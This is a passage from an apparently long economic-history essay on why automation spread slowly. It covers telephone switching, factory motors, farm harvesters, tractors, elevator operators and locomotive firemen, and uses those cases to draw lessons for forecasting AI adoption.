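Feigenbaum and Gross explain most of those six decades by the size of the places that AT&T served. A network with Q subscribers has Q(Q − 1)/2 possible connections, so 45,000 subscribers have more than a billion. They assume that the cost of manual service rises with the number of possible connections. If switching by hand costs c per possible connection and a machine reduces this to c′, the saving is approximately

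(c − c′) × Q² / 2

A city with 40,000 subscribers has 20 times as many as a town with 2,000, but under this formula it saves 400 times as much. The machine therefore pays for itself in the city long before the town. As machines improve and towns grow, more places pass the break-even point, but the smallest can take decades. In 1917, AT&T accordingly advised automating only large cities with several exchanges and keeping operators elsewhere.

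City records match this order.

| First changeover | Average adult population in 1910 |
|---|---|
| Before 1920 | 38,900 |
| 1921–1925 | 116,800 |
| 1926–1930 | 43,900 |
| 1931–1935 | 18,400 |
| 1936–1940 | 9,100 |
| None by April 1940 | 4,100 |

By 1940, 98 percent of the 50 largest cities had begun or completed the change to automatic switching, compared with 31 percent of cities ranked 101 to 500 and 7 percent of smaller ones. Small places made up much of the national total, since 43.5 percent of Americans lived in rural areas. Catalina had only about 2,000 people when its operators left.

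The squared formula probably exaggerates the difference, because it counts every possible connection, while operators handle only the calls people make. Between 1902 and 1917, when nearly all switching was manual, the number of American telephones grew almost fivefold, yet the industry's employees per million calls fell from 15.5 to 12.0. Much of that growth was in new places instead of larger exchanges, so the national figures do not disprove rising costs within a city. But they make it unlikely that labour per call grew in proportion to the network. Explaining the order of the changeovers requires only that larger places saved more, and the evidence for that is strong.

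### Why independent companies automated first

Independent companies served most of the cities in the table that changed over before 1920, and many independents served much smaller places. Thousands of these companies entered the business after Alexander Graham Bell's original patents expired in 1894, mainly in small towns and the countryside. Strowger's company opened the first commercial automatic exchange in La Porte, Indiana, in 1892. Price reports that about 300,000 American subscribers had automatic service by 1910. Price compares this with a total of more than 11 million subscribers, but the FCC's *Statistics of the Communications Industry in the United States* (1957), from the federal telephone regulator, lists only 7.6 million telephones for that year. The share with automatic service was therefore around 3 or 4 percent.

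Small exchanges had a particular reason to automate, because many villages could not afford to pay someone to sit at the switchboard all night when almost nobody called. A machine could provide service around the clock. The early machines also worked best on a small scale, because the equipment cost more per customer as an exchange grew. In Price's simplified count, 8 customers need 64 interconnections and 9 need 81. Manual switching also became harder with size, so the choice in a city depended on which cost rose faster. Before the late 1910s, AT&T's tests showed no clear advantage for the machine.

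The integral-task model suggests another reason. An independent company opening its first exchange in 1896 had no operators to dismiss and no existing numbers or telephones to replace, so it could choose everything to suit the switch. Bell had already built a national business around operators, and used automatic equipment only as a stopgap in places too small to justify an operator.

### Timing the spread of dial telephones

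The shares for 1930 and 1940 are enough to fit a logistic curve. At 32 percent, the odds are 0.32/0.68, or 0.47. At 60 percent, they are 1.5. They grew by a factor of 3.19 in ten years, so

k = ln 3.19 / 10 ≈ 0.116

10–90 lag = 4.39 / 0.116 ≈ 38 years

The curve reaches 10 percent in about 1917, 90 percent in about 1955 and 99 percent in about 1976. The Catalina exchange closed near the last of these dates, but other records show that the curve is wrong at both ends.

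| Year | Fitted curve | Recorded share |
|---|---|---|
| 1917 | 10% | 0% |
| 1925 | 21% | 12% |
| 1930 | 32% | 32% |
| 1940 | 60% | 60% |
| 1951 | 84% | 77% |

The 1925 figure comes from *Time*, which reported 1,496,000 automatic telephones among 12,720,000 in the Bell System. The number of automatic telephones had grown by half in a year, so their share must have passed 10 percent during 1925. The 1951 figure comes from *1951 telephone industry* (2012), a reprinted reference article. If the pace of the 1930s resumed after 1951, the share reached 90 percent in about 1960, which makes the 10–90 lag about 35 years. The fitted lag of 38 years is close to this only because the fitted curve reaches both thresholds too early.

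The diffusion chart in Feigenbaum and Gross, which runs from 1913 to 1972, is also not a smooth curve. Adoption slowed after the Great Depression began, when telephone companies planned few changeovers, and again during the Second World War, when the government restricted the use of copper.

The curve also fits poorly at the end. It puts about 0.8 percent of telephones on manual service in 1978. The companies that reported to the FCC had nearly 50 million telephones in 1955, and 0.8 percent of those would be about 400,000, far more than Catalina's population. The last manual exchange therefore closed long after the system became 99 percent automatic, so its closing date is a poor measure of how long near-complete automation took.

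### Rival explanations

The Depression and the war probably delayed the 90 percent mark more than Feigenbaum and Gross suggest. They argue convincingly that both interruptions were too short to explain a delay lasting into the 1970s. But between 1925 and 1930, the odds of a telephone having a dial grew at a rate of about 0.25 a year, more than twice the rate of the following decade. At the earlier rate, dial would have reached 90 percent in about 1942 instead of 1960. The two interruptions account for at most those 18 years, because growth would have slowed anyway once most large cities had changed over.

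The effect of AT&T's regulated monopoly is harder to assess. Regulators limited its return on capital, which could have weakened its interest in cutting costs. But the same rules allowed a company with more equipment to request higher rates, and newspapers often reported rate increases alongside a changeover. Feigenbaum and Gross also point to Britain, where the first automatic exchange opened in 1912 and the last manual one closed in 1976, and to Australia, where the dates were 1912 and 1991. These cases make American regulation an unlikely cause of the delay. Monopoly remains a possible cause, because state postal services ran the telephones in both countries.

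Competition might have pushed AT&T to move faster, or it might have divided the market into companies too small to recover the investment. Nobody can test this directly for American telephones, but Feigenbaum and Gross favour the second view, partly because a study of cement plants found that those facing more competition were less likely to install fuel-efficient kilns.

A shortage of operators may also have led Bell to automate. Price thinks the steep rise in wages during and after the First World War was probably the most important reason Bell changed its mind. Feigenbaum and Gross did not find that cities with higher employment among young women automated earlier. Both could be right, because a nationwide rise in wages would affect when Bell began without affecting which cities went first. AT&T's growth also contributed to the shortage. In the decade before a city's changeover, the share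 of its young, white, American-born women who worked as operators rose by about a quarter.

### The operators who remained

Dial telephones at first replaced operators only on local calls. Operators still handled long-distance, information and emergency calls, and calls for customers without a dial. Bell began a trial of customer-dialled long-distance service in Englewood, New Jersey, in November 1951, when more than three quarters of Bell's telephones already had dials. By the end of that year, according to *1951 telephone industry*, operators could dial about 38 percent of long-distance calls without help from an operator at the other end.

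How much work this left depends on whether one counts calls or operators' time. The FCC recorded 77.3 billion local calls and 2.6 billion long-distance calls in 1955, so about 3 percent were long-distance. But if a long-distance call took ten times as much of an operator's time as a local one, long-distance calls would account for a quarter of the work in a fully manual system. The dial share measures the automation of local switching well, but it overstates how much of the operators' whole job machines had taken over.

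Employment figures would have misled an observer even more. Price reports that the number of operators grew from about 178,000 in 1920 to 342,000 around mid-century as demand for telephone service rose, then fell below 250,000 by 1960. In 1964 the economist Elizabeth Faulkner Baker suggested that the decline might be nearly over, because no foreseeable machine could handle the remaining variety of calls. Bell installed its first permanent electronic switching system the next year, and by 1984 only 40,000 operators remained.

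### Factory electricity

Factory owners faced a similar problem with electric motors, although a motor replaced a steam engine instead of a worker. The economist Paul David made the case famous in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), which compared it with the slow effect of computers on productivity. Much of the technical history comes from Warren Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983).

In a typical factory of the 1880s, a steam engine or water wheel turned long metal shafts that hung below the ceilings. Leather belts carried the motion from the shafts to each machine. All the shafts turned even if only a few machines were in use, and much of the power was lost to friction. Owners placed machines where a belt could reach them, and stacked the work on several floors to keep the shafts short.

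Many of the first factory owners to electrify replaced the steam engine with one large motor. They kept the shafts and belts, along with most of the friction and the old floor plan. This might save some fuel, but power was only a few percent of the cost of most products. If power accounts for 3 percent of a factory's costs, cutting the power bill by a third lowers total costs by 1 percent.

Engineers next divided machines into groups, each driven by its own motor through a short shaft. Eventually they gave every machine its own motor. This arrangement, called unit drive, became common only around the 1920s. With the shafts gone, owners could arrange machines in the order of the work, use lighter, single-storey buildings, and run cranes overhead where the shafts had been. Workers could stop or repair one machine without stopping the others. Most of the gain therefore came from redesigning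 the factory, so an owner with a sound old building had good reason to wait.

Thomas Edison opened the Pearl Street power station in New York in 1882. In 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the power capacity driving machinery in American factories. They supplied slightly more than half by about 1920 and 78 percent by 1929. A logistic curve through 5 percent in 1899 and 78 percent in 1929 takes about 31 years to rise from 10 to 90 percent, from roughly 1904 to 1936. These shares include large motors turning old shafts, so the redesign of factories came later than the figures suggest. David found that the growth of electric motors could statistically account for about half of the acceleration in manufacturing productivity in the 1920s, some forty years after Pearl Street opened.

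The need for redesign delayed factory electrification, and so did the price of electricity from power stations, which later fell relative to other inputs. A factory owner could electrify in stages and gain a little from each, as in the version of the model with a small β, whereas a telephone exchange had to change its switch, telephones and numbers together. This difference matters for forecasting because partial automation of a connected task can be common in one industry and almost absent in another, even if both need extensive redesign.

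### A check for a present-day task

The same reasoning applies to a task that an AI system might take over. The American Enterprise Institute's *To understand AI adoption focus on the interdependencies* uses the switchboard to argue that adoption depends on how a technology fits into the rest of the firm. To assess that fit, a forecaster can list every task that feeds into the given task or uses its output, then count how many would need to be redesigned.

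Suppose an insurer wants AI to decide how much to pay for damage to a car.

| Connected task | Does it need a redesign? |
|---|---|
| Customer reports the damage | Yes, to supply photographs in a standard form |
| Clerk checks the policy | No |
| Staff update repair prices | No |
| Garage agrees to the repair | Yes, to accept an estimate made without an inspection |
| Finance department pays the claim | No |
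| Staff hear appeals | Yes, to review the machine's reasons |

Three of the six need a redesign. The share was much higher for the switchboard. Feigenbaum and Gross's diagram shows call switching alongside 14 other parts of the telephone business, from handsets to regulators, and their list of necessary changes covers all of those parts except pay phones. Hybrid seed corn is at the other extreme. Farmers could plant it without greatly changing how they farmed, and its 10–90 lag was only 4 to 12 years. Feigenbaum and Gross cite detecting financial fraud as an AI application that fits into existing work, and drug discovery as one that does not.

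The count does not convert directly into years, and it has little to do with whether a task is a weak link, meaning one that output cannot do without. To interpret the count, it helps to ask whether the firm would gain from automating the task before it finished the redesign, as factory owners did and AT&T could not, and who controls each change. The insurer can rewrite its own appeals procedure, perhaps with AI doing some of the work, but it needs the garages' consent to change how they agree to repairs. A forecaster should also count the redesigns that each new site must repeat separately from those a firm does only once. AT&T had to work out only once how to put letters on a dial, but it had to replace the telephones and directories in every town.

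## Delay from machine cost and replacement: cotton, tomatoes and tractors

Automation can also be slow even when little else has to change with the machine, because the machine may cost too much for most potential users or they may already own equipment that still works. Both problems are well documented in American farming, where officials tracked for decades how much of each crop machines harvested and how many horses farmers kept. The tomato harvester took about 3 years to go from 10 to 90 percent adoption, the cotton picker 16 and the tractor 32.

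### When a machine pays

A harvester costs its owner much the same each year whether it picks 20 acres or 200. Let F be the yearly cost of owning it, including depreciation, interest and storage. Let v be its running cost per acre, and h the cost of harvesting an acre by hand. On a farm of A acres the machine is cheaper when F/A + v is less than h, so the break-even acreage is

A* = F / (h − v)

Suppose a cotton picker costs $2,000 a year to own and $10 an acre to run. Hand pickers earn 10 cents a pound and an acre yields 300 pounds, so hand picking costs $30 an acre. The machine breaks even at 2,000 / (30 − 10), or 100 acres. If better seed and fertiliser raise the yield to 400 pounds, hand picking costs $40 an acre and the break-even size falls to 67 acres. A one-third rise in the wage, with the yield still at 300 pounds, would have the same effect.

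Olmstead and Rhode warn in *Reshaping the Landscape* (2001) against treating this threshold as fixed. Between 1915 and 1922, at least 40 percent of tractors did some work for hire, so a small farm could use one without buying it. Other farmers bought or rented more land to suit their tractors. In Illinois in 1916, about a third of the owners who called their tractors profitable had enlarged their farms, by an average of 120 acres. The relevant acreage is therefore the total that one tractor can serve, which may include several farms.

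A farmer who already owns working equipment should keep it as long as its running cost is below the full cost of the new machine, purchase included, because the money spent on the old equipment is gone. Suppose a team of horses costs $600 a year in feed and care and has no resale value, while a tractor that does the same work costs $500 a year to run and $250 a year to own. The farmer keeps the horses, since $600 is less than $750. When the team dies, the farmer buys a tractor, because a new team would cost $800 a year, including $200 to own it.

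If every farmer faces these costs, all new purchases are tractors from the first year, but tractors replace horses only as fast as the horses die. When equipment lasts L years and its ages are evenly spread, owners replace 1/L of it each year. The new equipment's share then takes 0.8 × L years to rise from 10 to 90 percent, or 12 years for equipment that lasts 15. Economists call this replacement capital turnover.

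### The cotton picker

Hand pickers used little more than sacks, so cotton growers had almost no old equipment to wear out before they could switch to machines. The machine's cost relative to hand picking delayed its adoption, and that relative cost varied a great deal between regions. *Better Opportunities or Worse* (Grove and Heinicke, 2003) compares the costs of machine and hand picking, including expenses that earlier studies had missed, such as transporting and housing workers.

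| Region | Machine and hand cost, 1949 | Machine and hand cost, 1964 | Year machines passed 10% | 10–90 lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West | 6.9 and 13.1 | 3.3 and 10.5 | 1951 | 11 years |
| Mississippi Delta states | 9.4 and 11.8 | 5.6 and 7.7 | 1953 | 14 years |
| Southeast | 11.1 and 10.7 | 8.0 and 8.5 | 1960 | 9 years |

The costs are in cents per pound of cotton fibre, at 1960 prices. They explain the order in which the regions began using mechanical pickers. When International Harvester started commercial production in 1948, machine picking was much cheaper than hand picking in the West and modestly cheaper in the Delta. In the Southeast it cost more than hand picking in nine of the twelve years from 1949 to 1960, and did not become consistently cheaper until 1961.

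These figures also give a rough adoption lag, which historians can seldom measure. In the Delta, machines were cheaper on average from 1949 but did not pick 90 percent of the crop until about 1967, a lag of about 18 years. The same calculation gives about 13 years in the West and 8 in the Southeast. The regional averages include many farms where the machine did not yet save money, so the true lags were shorter, particularly in the Delta, where the average saving was small.

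Weeds were one reason for the Delta's delay. The West's dry soils had few, but in the humid South workers thinned and weeded the fields by hand until the late 1950s. A plantation that kept families for the weeding also had people to pick in the autumn, so a machine saved it less than the picking costs alone suggest. Tractors and herbicides eventually removed the need for hand weeding. Even large plantations started machine picking at very different times. The Hopson Plantation in Mississippi picked its whole crop with experimental machines from 1944, while Lee Wilson and Company, with 50,000 acres in Arkansas, began machine picking only in the late 1950s. Some landowners kept their workers on and bought machines as people left.

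Terrain and climate affected how much cotton a machine could pick in a year. Heinicke and Grove report that mechanical pickers could run four times as many hours a season in the West, where the harvest was longer and drier and the fields were large and flat. One operator in the North Carolina hills returned a picker to the dealer because the slopes were too steep and the terraces too narrow.

The main change over time was in yields. American cotton yields rose from 273 pounds an acre in the late 1940s to 475 in the early 1960s, which lowered the break-even acreage, as in the example. Government experts predicted that machines could pick 10 percent of the Arkansas crop in 1955, but machines picked 25 percent. International Harvester estimated in 1947 that it could sell 7,113 pickers, and by 1963 it had sold more than 24,000. Both forecasts were too low partly because the forecasters underestimated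 how much the rest of cotton growing would change.

The Southeast's rapid mechanisation is harder to explain by cost, because machine picking there was only 6 percent cheaper than hand picking even in 1964. Grove and Heinicke attribute it largely to the experience of earlier adopters. By 1960 growers elsewhere had learned to mechanise the whole crop, and cotton gins, which separate fibre from seed, could handle the damper, dirtier cotton that machines picked. Heinicke and Grove could not measure this learning directly. A shrinking crop may also have helped, since many southeastern growers gave up cotton on poor land in the late 1950s and never replanted all of it. If those fields were the least suited to machines, losing them would have raised the share of the crop picked by machine even if growers bought no new machines.

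Schooling is a weaker explanation. In 1950 the median adult had 11.6 years of schooling in California and 7.6 in Louisiana. One of Heinicke and Grove's calculations attributes 86 percent of the gap in machine picking between the two states in 1951 to that difference, but the estimated effect of schooling ranges from negative to strongly positive depending on the time lag they assume. Machine costs alone could account for about 90 percent of the same gap, so the two explanations overlap. Schooling also cannot explain differences within the South, since South Carolina had the same median as Louisiana but reached 10 percent machine picking a decade later.

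Economists disagree about how much of the decline in hand picking came from higher wages elsewhere and how much from cheaper machines. Peterson and Kislev (1986), in *The Cotton Harvester in Retrospect*, attributed 79 percent to higher pay outside farming, which drew workers away, and 21 percent to cheaper machine harvesting. Grove and Heinicke reply that pay for picking fell by 31 percent after inflation between 1949 and 1964, whereas a shortage of pickers should have raised it. In one version of their model, cheaper machine harvesting accounts for 47 percent of the decline and outside wages for 4 percent. Another version, which leaves crop yields out of growers' demand for labour, attributes 10 percent to machine harvesting and 26 percent to outside wages. The split is uncertain, but falling pay is good evidence that growers' need for pickers shrank faster than the supply. High wages during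 the Second World War may still have encouraged manufacturers to develop the machine.

Government farm programmes both sped up and slowed mechanisation. From 1946, Congress funded research to adapt cotton plants, gins and weeding to machine harvesting. When officials lifted limits on cotton planting from 1951 to 1953, western growers planted far more and harvested all of the increase by machine. The limits then returned, and the West's machine share fell for two years. In the Delta, mechanisation stalled in the mid-1950s. Heinicke and Grove suspect the Soil Bank, which paid farmers to take land out of crops such as cotton from 1956 to 1958. With less cotton to pick, growers needed fewer workers and could pay them less, so they had less reason to use machines. Bad weather in 1957 also kept pickers out of the fields.

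### The tomato harvester

The harvesting of California's processing tomatoes, which go to canneries, is among the fastest well-documented cases of automation, though development was slow by comparison. Jack Hanna, a plant breeder at the University of California, Davis, had been selecting tougher tomatoes for years when he began working in 1949 with the engineer Coby Lorenzen, who was designing a harvester. Workers had picked each field several times as the fruit ripened, but the machine cut the whole plant and could harvest it only once. Hanna therefore needed a tomato that ripened all at once, came off the vine easily and survived rough handling. He bred a variety called VF145 to meet these requirements.

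*Contradictory Impacts*, from The Henry Ford museum, dates the first commercial tomato harvester to 1961, while other sources give 1962. The machine-harvested shares below combine the museum's figures with those in the California Department of Food and Agriculture's *Tomato Production CA*, Soundings' *Revolution in the Tomato Industry* and Vegetable Growers News' *Decades of development lead to mechanization of agriculture* (2016).

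| Harvest | Share picked by machine |
|---|---|
| 1961 | 0.5% |
| 1964 | 3% |
| 1965 | 20–25% |
| 1966 | 70% |
| 1967 | 80% |
| 1968 | more than 90% |
| 1970 | 95% or more |

Machines first harvested more than 10 percent of the tomato crop in 1965 and more than 90 percent in 1968, a 10–90 lag of about three years. Like the telephone switch, the harvester required changes to related work. But university researchers had made the hardest change, developing a new kind of tomato, before growers bought many machines, and they had to do it only once for the whole state. Canneries also adjusted their equipment and, according to UC Davis' *tomato harvester*, stopped paying more for hand-picked fruit.

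A change in immigration policy strongly affected the timing. Under the bracero programme, a series of agreements between the United States and Mexico that began in 1942, American farms hired Mexican workers for a few weeks or months at a time. At the programme's height, nearly half a million came each year. The Kennedy administration made them much more expensive to hire in 1962, and the Johnson administration ended the programme on 31 December 1964. Supporters of ending it expected farm wages to rise.

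Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2017), in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, tested that expectation with records from government archives. They compared states that had relied heavily on braceros, such as California and Texas, with states that had employed few or none, before and after 1964. Their model implies that, in a state where braceros had been 30 percent of the workforce, wages should have risen by about 12 percent if farms could not change their methods, and by about 3 percent if farms could buy more of the equipment they already used but not switch to a new technique. The data rule out both predictions. Wages rose no faster in the states that lost the most workers, and employment of American seasonal workers did not noticeably increase.

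One explanation comes from the model, in which the wage stays near the level where hand and machine harvesting cost a grower the same, as long as both methods are in use. If workers leave, more growers switch to machines until the remaining workers are enough for those who still harvest by hand, so the wage hardly moves. This matches what happened with tomatoes. Machine harvesting jumped in California right after the programme ended, but not in Ohio, which the change did not affect. Six crops that had depended on braceros had no comparable machine for growers to switch to, and output of five of them fell substantially.

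Clemens and colleagues call their evidence on machines suggestive, and a comparison of two states cannot rule out that other differences between them explain the result. Growers may instead have let the programme end because machines were already about to replace the workers. Votes in Congress are evidence against this, since representatives of the states that used braceros most supported the programme to the end.

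California's processing tomato harvest fell from 3.0 million tons in 1964 to 2.5 million in 1965, according to USDA's *California Processing Tomatoes, 1920-2006* (2007), and the price growers received rose by 40 percent. By 1968 the harvest had reached 4.9 million tons. Growers would probably have bought the machine eventually even without the policy, because it halved harvesting costs, according to *Invention & Technology*. The western cotton picker offered a similar saving, and its 10–90 lag was 11 years, eight years longer than the tomato harvester's. That difference overstates the policy's effect, because tomato growers also had a crop designed for the machine.

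Policy can also slow automation. Bracero labour had temporarily held back machine picking in western cotton. The *Choices* article "Innovations for a Shrinking Agricultural Workforce" argues that plentiful immigrant labour later gave American farms little reason to invest in labour-saving machines. It also describes a 1979 lawsuit against the University of California for spending public money on the tomato harvester. Machines already picked nearly the whole crop by then, so the suit came too late to affect how quickly growers adopted the harvester.

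### Tractors and horses

The tractor took much longer, and how much longer depends on the measure. Olmstead and Rhode estimated the pulling power of all the tractors and working animals on American farms.

| Year | Tractors' share of pulling power | Farms with a tractor | Animal power, million horsepower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 11% | 4% | 21.0 |
| 1930 | 40% | 14% | 16.5 |
| 1940 | 65% | 23% | 13.6 |
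| 1950 | 88% | 47% | 7.7 |
| 1960 | 97% | 72% (1959) | 3.0 |

Interpolating between these dates puts the tractors' share of power at 10 percent in about 1920 and 90 percent in about 1952, a lag of 32 years. That is still shorter than Grübler's average of 41 years. But the share rose partly because farmers added tractors without giving up horses. Total pulling power more than quadrupled between 1910 and 1960, while the area of harvested cropland stayed about the same. By 1940 tractors supplied 65 percent of the power, yet animal power had fallen by only 35 percent since 1920. Even in 1969 only 81 percent of farms had a tractor, though many of the others were small farms that hired one when they needed it.

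Early tractors replaced horses for only a few tasks. The giant machines of the 1900s could plough and drive threshing equipment, but no tractor could weed between rows of growing plants until the Farmall of 1924. Rubber tyres, introduced in 1932, let tractors haul loads on roads and travel between scattered fields, and within six years 95 percent of new American tractors had them. Olmstead and Rhode conclude that by the early 1940s most farms no longer needed horses. Until then, it usually made sense for a farm with a tractor to keep draft animals too, and in 1940 four fifths of farms with a tractor also had horses or mules.

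Tractors also came to last longer. The depreciation rates that Olmstead and Rhode use imply a working life of about 7 years in 1920, 12 in 1940 and 18 in 1960. Leaving interest aside, extending the life of a $1,000 tractor from 7 years to 18 lowers the annual cost of owning it from $143 to $56, which cuts the part of the break-even acreage due to ownership costs by more than half.

Most of the horses left in the 1930s and 1940s were survivors of an earlier period. By the mid-1920s, animals made up only 15 to 30 percent of the new pulling power that farmers added each year, except at the bottom of the Great Depression. Breeders had anticipated the change. In six important breeding states, the number of registered stallions and male donkeys by the mid-1920s was typically less than a third of what it had been a decade earlier. The average age of farm horses and mules rose from about 9 years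 in 1923 to more than 12.5 in 1935. Hecht and McKibben (1960), in *Efficiency of Labor*, estimated that about 3 million were left at the start of 1960, down from a peak of 26.7 million in 1918.

Falling horse prices prolonged the switch from horses to tractors. After inflation, a mature horse in 1925 cost less than half of what it had in 1915. Tractors also freed land that had grown feed, which made feed cheaper. In Kentucky, Tennessee, Alabama and Mississippi, only 1.3 percent of farms had a tractor in 1925, but horse prices there had already halved since 1920, partly because northern farms and cities were getting rid of their horses. Tractor dealers in California shipped horses they had taken in part exchange to the South. A new machine can therefore slow its own spread by making the old equipment cheaper to buy and run.

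Even if every horse worked for 20 years, the 0.8 × L rule gives only 16 years, so replacement alone cannot account for the 32 years. Economists disagree about whether the remaining delay came from obstacles such as scarce credit and small farms or, as Manuelli and Seshadri argue, from slowly improving tractors and low farm wages.

Wages mattered partly because horses needed so much care. By 1944, tractors were saving American farmers 1.7 billion hours of work a year, 45 percent of it from no longer looking after animals. Hecht and McKibben report that farm wages more than tripled between the late 1920s and 1958. The average price of tractors, trucks and cars rose almost as much, but the price of fuel and other motor supplies rose by only about 30 percent. Relative to wages, tractors therefore became much cheaper to run but hardly any cheaper to buy, unless one allows for improvements in the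 tractors themselves.

Farm size also explains little of the spread of tractors in Olmstead and Rhode's statistics. Larger farms did adopt sooner, but growth in cropland per farm explains about 8 percent of the increase in tractor use between 1920 and 1960, measured in log odds. Falling tractor and fuel costs relative to wages explain another 22 percent. Most of the rest comes from changes common to all states in a given year. These include farmers hearing about tractors and learning to use them as well as better tractors, so the figures cannot fully settle the dispute. Advocates of the horse complained that banks accepted tractors as security for loans but refused horses, so a general shortage of credit for tractors is unlikely to be a main cause of the delay, though it may have delayed adoption on small farms. The evidence suggests that the tractor's limits and low wages explain most of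 the delay before 1940, and that surviving horses explain much of the delay afterward.

The date when most buyers switched to a machine is a closer guide for forecasters to when it became good enough than the date when it did nearly all the work. Tractors dominated new purchases by the mid-1920s, more than 25 years before they supplied 90 percent of the power in use.

### Comparing the three and checking a new case

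| | Cotton picker | Tomato harvester | Tractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial start | 1948 | 1961 or 1962 | 1900s |
| Machine share passed 10% | 1951 | 1965 | about 1920 |
| 10–90 lag | 16 years; 9 to 14 within regions | 3 years | 32 years |
| Life of equipment | Almost no old equipment to replace | Almost no old equipment to replace | Horses often worked past 12 years; tractors lasted 7 years in 1920 and 18 in 1960 |
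| Main cause of speed or delay | Low yields and hand weeding in the South | A crop bred for the machine, and the loss of guest workers | Early tractors did few tasks, and horses lasted |

Forecasters can work out the same costs for a machine that is not yet widely used. It helps to ask who owns the old equipment, how long it lasts, and at what scale the new machine becomes profitable.

Suppose a haulage company owns its lorries, which last 10 years and have little resale value. Each costs $120,000 a year to operate, including $70,000 for a driver. A self-driving lorry costs $125,000 a year, including its purchase, so the company keeps its old lorries while they last. A new ordinary lorry would cost $150,000 a year, because buying it adds $30,000 a year to the operating cost, so the company replaces each old lorry with a self-driving one when it wears out. The 10–90 lag is then about 8 years.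 If the cost of a self-driving lorry fell to $105,000 a year, the company would save money by scrapping working lorries, and could switch as fast as manufacturers could build new ones. A company that rents its lorries by the month could switch as soon as self-driving ones cost less than $150,000 a year.

A company could still have too few lorries to justify the purchase. If self-driving lorries also need a control room that costs $2 million a year, and each lorry saves $25,000 a year compared with an ordinary new one, the company needs at least 80 of them to cover that cost. A company with ten would have to wait for a cheaper control room or share one with other firms, as small farms shared tractors.

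## Delay from rules, contracts and trust: elevators, trains, cockpits and print shops

A machine may be cheaper than a worker and fit easily into the rest of the business, yet go unused because someone with the power to refuse it does so. A regulator may require a person to be present, a union contract may protect the job, or customers may stay away. Such delays are easy to overstate, because part of the wait between the machine's arrival and the end of the job usually has an ordinary technical or financial cause. The part due to rules, contracts or distrust is

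added delay = (year the human role ended − year the machine was ready) − years the change would have taken anyway

Nobody can observe the last term. The best substitute is a similar employer who was free to automate, and not every case has one.

### Elevator operators

Elevator operator is the one occupation whose disappearance Bessen attributed mainly to machines. *Remembering When Driverless Elevators Drew Skepticism* (Henn, 2015) describes the public's fear of riding without an operator. Driverless elevators existed in 1900, but riders saw no operator and walked out. The public took more than fifty years to feel comfortable with them.

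Much of that delay was technical. Elevator World's *The History of Operatorless Elevators*, a series by the architectural historian Lee Gray, shows that the first operatorless elevators suited private houses and small apartment buildings. Riders opened and closed the doors themselves, and the car answered only one call at a time. It could stop level with the floor only if it travelled slowly. In 1925 three engineers at Otis, the elevator manufacturer, applied for patents on a system that let one car collect everyone travelling in the same direction. Gray notes that busy buildings typically still did not use the operatorless version. Some owners employed operators for the rush hours and let riders press the buttons at quieter times. In an undated advertisement, Otis told customers that busy buildings needed full-time attendants to prevent crowding.

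Self-service elevators for large, busy buildings were ready in about 1950. The Health Care Blog quotes the engineer Stephen Nichols, who dates automatic doors to 1948 and the first operatorless elevator to 1950, in a Dallas office building. Small buildings had used elevators without operators for decades, so the 1950 date makes sense only for large ones. TIME's *Goods & Services* column reported Otis's claim that a new electronic system in Evanston, Illinois, had made self-service practical in busy offices for the first time.

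The U.S. Census Bureau's *Major Occupation Group of the Experienced Civilian Labor Force, by Sex*, part of a collection of historical statistics, also gives counts for detailed occupations.

| Year | Elevator operators | Locomotive firemen |
|---|---|---|
| 1910 | 25,000 | 76,000 |
| 1920 | 41,000 | 91,000 |
| 1930 | 68,000 | 67,000 |
| 1940 | 87,000 | 50,000 |
| 1950 | 94,000 | 56,000 |
| 1960 | 77,000 | 39,000 |
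| 1970 | 37,000 | 14,000 |

The number of elevator operators fell by 18 percent in the 1950s and by 52 percent in the 1960s. Distrust could explain the slow first decade, but so could the cost of converting old buildings. In a new building, the Evanston system cost only 2.5 percent more to install than elevators with operators, or $1,250 more if an ordinary pair cost $50,000. Gray cites a 1927 estimate that operators for two elevators running day and night cost about $4,000 a year, so even at 1920s wages the owner would recover the extra $1,250 in about four months. The owner of an old building with working elevators had to pay for the whole conversion. If that cost $30,000, recovering it would take seven and a half years at the same saving.

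Riders' nervousness would have affected new and old buildings alike, while conversion costs affected only old ones. Counting the new office buildings that still hired operators in the 1950s would therefore separate the two causes, but the census figures do not distinguish between buildings.

There is good evidence that some riders were uneasy. Elevator World's *Talking Elevators* describes passengers in the 1950s who struggled to work the elevator themselves, and recorded messages that Westinghouse and Otis developed to guide them. Manufacturers also provided a stop button and an emergency telephone, and advertised with pictures of children and grandmothers riding alone. Realtime1960s' *Elevator Man Headed for Extinction* (1963), a reposted press report, describes young women who would not board until about half a dozen people were in the car. By then, according to the operators' union, the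 number of operators in New York had fallen from 35,000 in 1950 to 10,000, so the unease had not stopped owners from automating. Freeman (2021), in *Working-Class New York*, gives a smaller fall, from just over 24,000 in 1950 to 11,000 in 1970. The two counts must cover different groups of workers.

The operators' bargaining power probably hastened their replacement. TIME reported that 15,000 elevator operators and other building workers in Manhattan went on strike in September 1945. *Our History*, by the union 32BJ SEIU, says the strike lasted six days, kept about 1.5 million people from work and ended with a ten-year peace agreement. Henn reports that building owners then demanded a change. The union later won severance pay, pensions and retraining for some operators, but Freeman finds it could not stop the job losses.

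Building rules seem to have mattered less. New York's 1911 building code limited elevators to 700 feet a minute because human operators could not safely control faster ones, according to *Safety Standards Enable Elevators to Reach New Heights* by ASME, the engineering society that writes the American elevator code. Taller buildings made the limit unworkable in the late 1920s, and the city's next revision allowed faster elevators with automatic controls.

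Distrust added at most about ten years to the delay in busy buildings, far fewer than the fifty in Henn's account. It added that many only if it explains all of the slow decline in the 1950s, and none if conversion costs explain all of it.

### Locomotive firemen

On a steam locomotive, the fireman fed the fire that heated the boiler. Diesel locomotives have no such fire, so switching to them eliminated the fireman's main task, but the job lasted much longer. Leventhal (1967), in the federal appeals court opinion *Brotherhood of Railroad Trainmen v. Akron & Barberton Belt Railroad Company*, traces the dispute over the job from the first diesels in the late 1920s. The firemen's union began signing agreements with individual railroads in 1933. In 1937 nearly all American railroads accepted a national agreement that put a fireman on practically every diesel, and a 1950 agreement kept similar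 terms. Some states also had full-crew laws, which set a minimum number of workers for each train.

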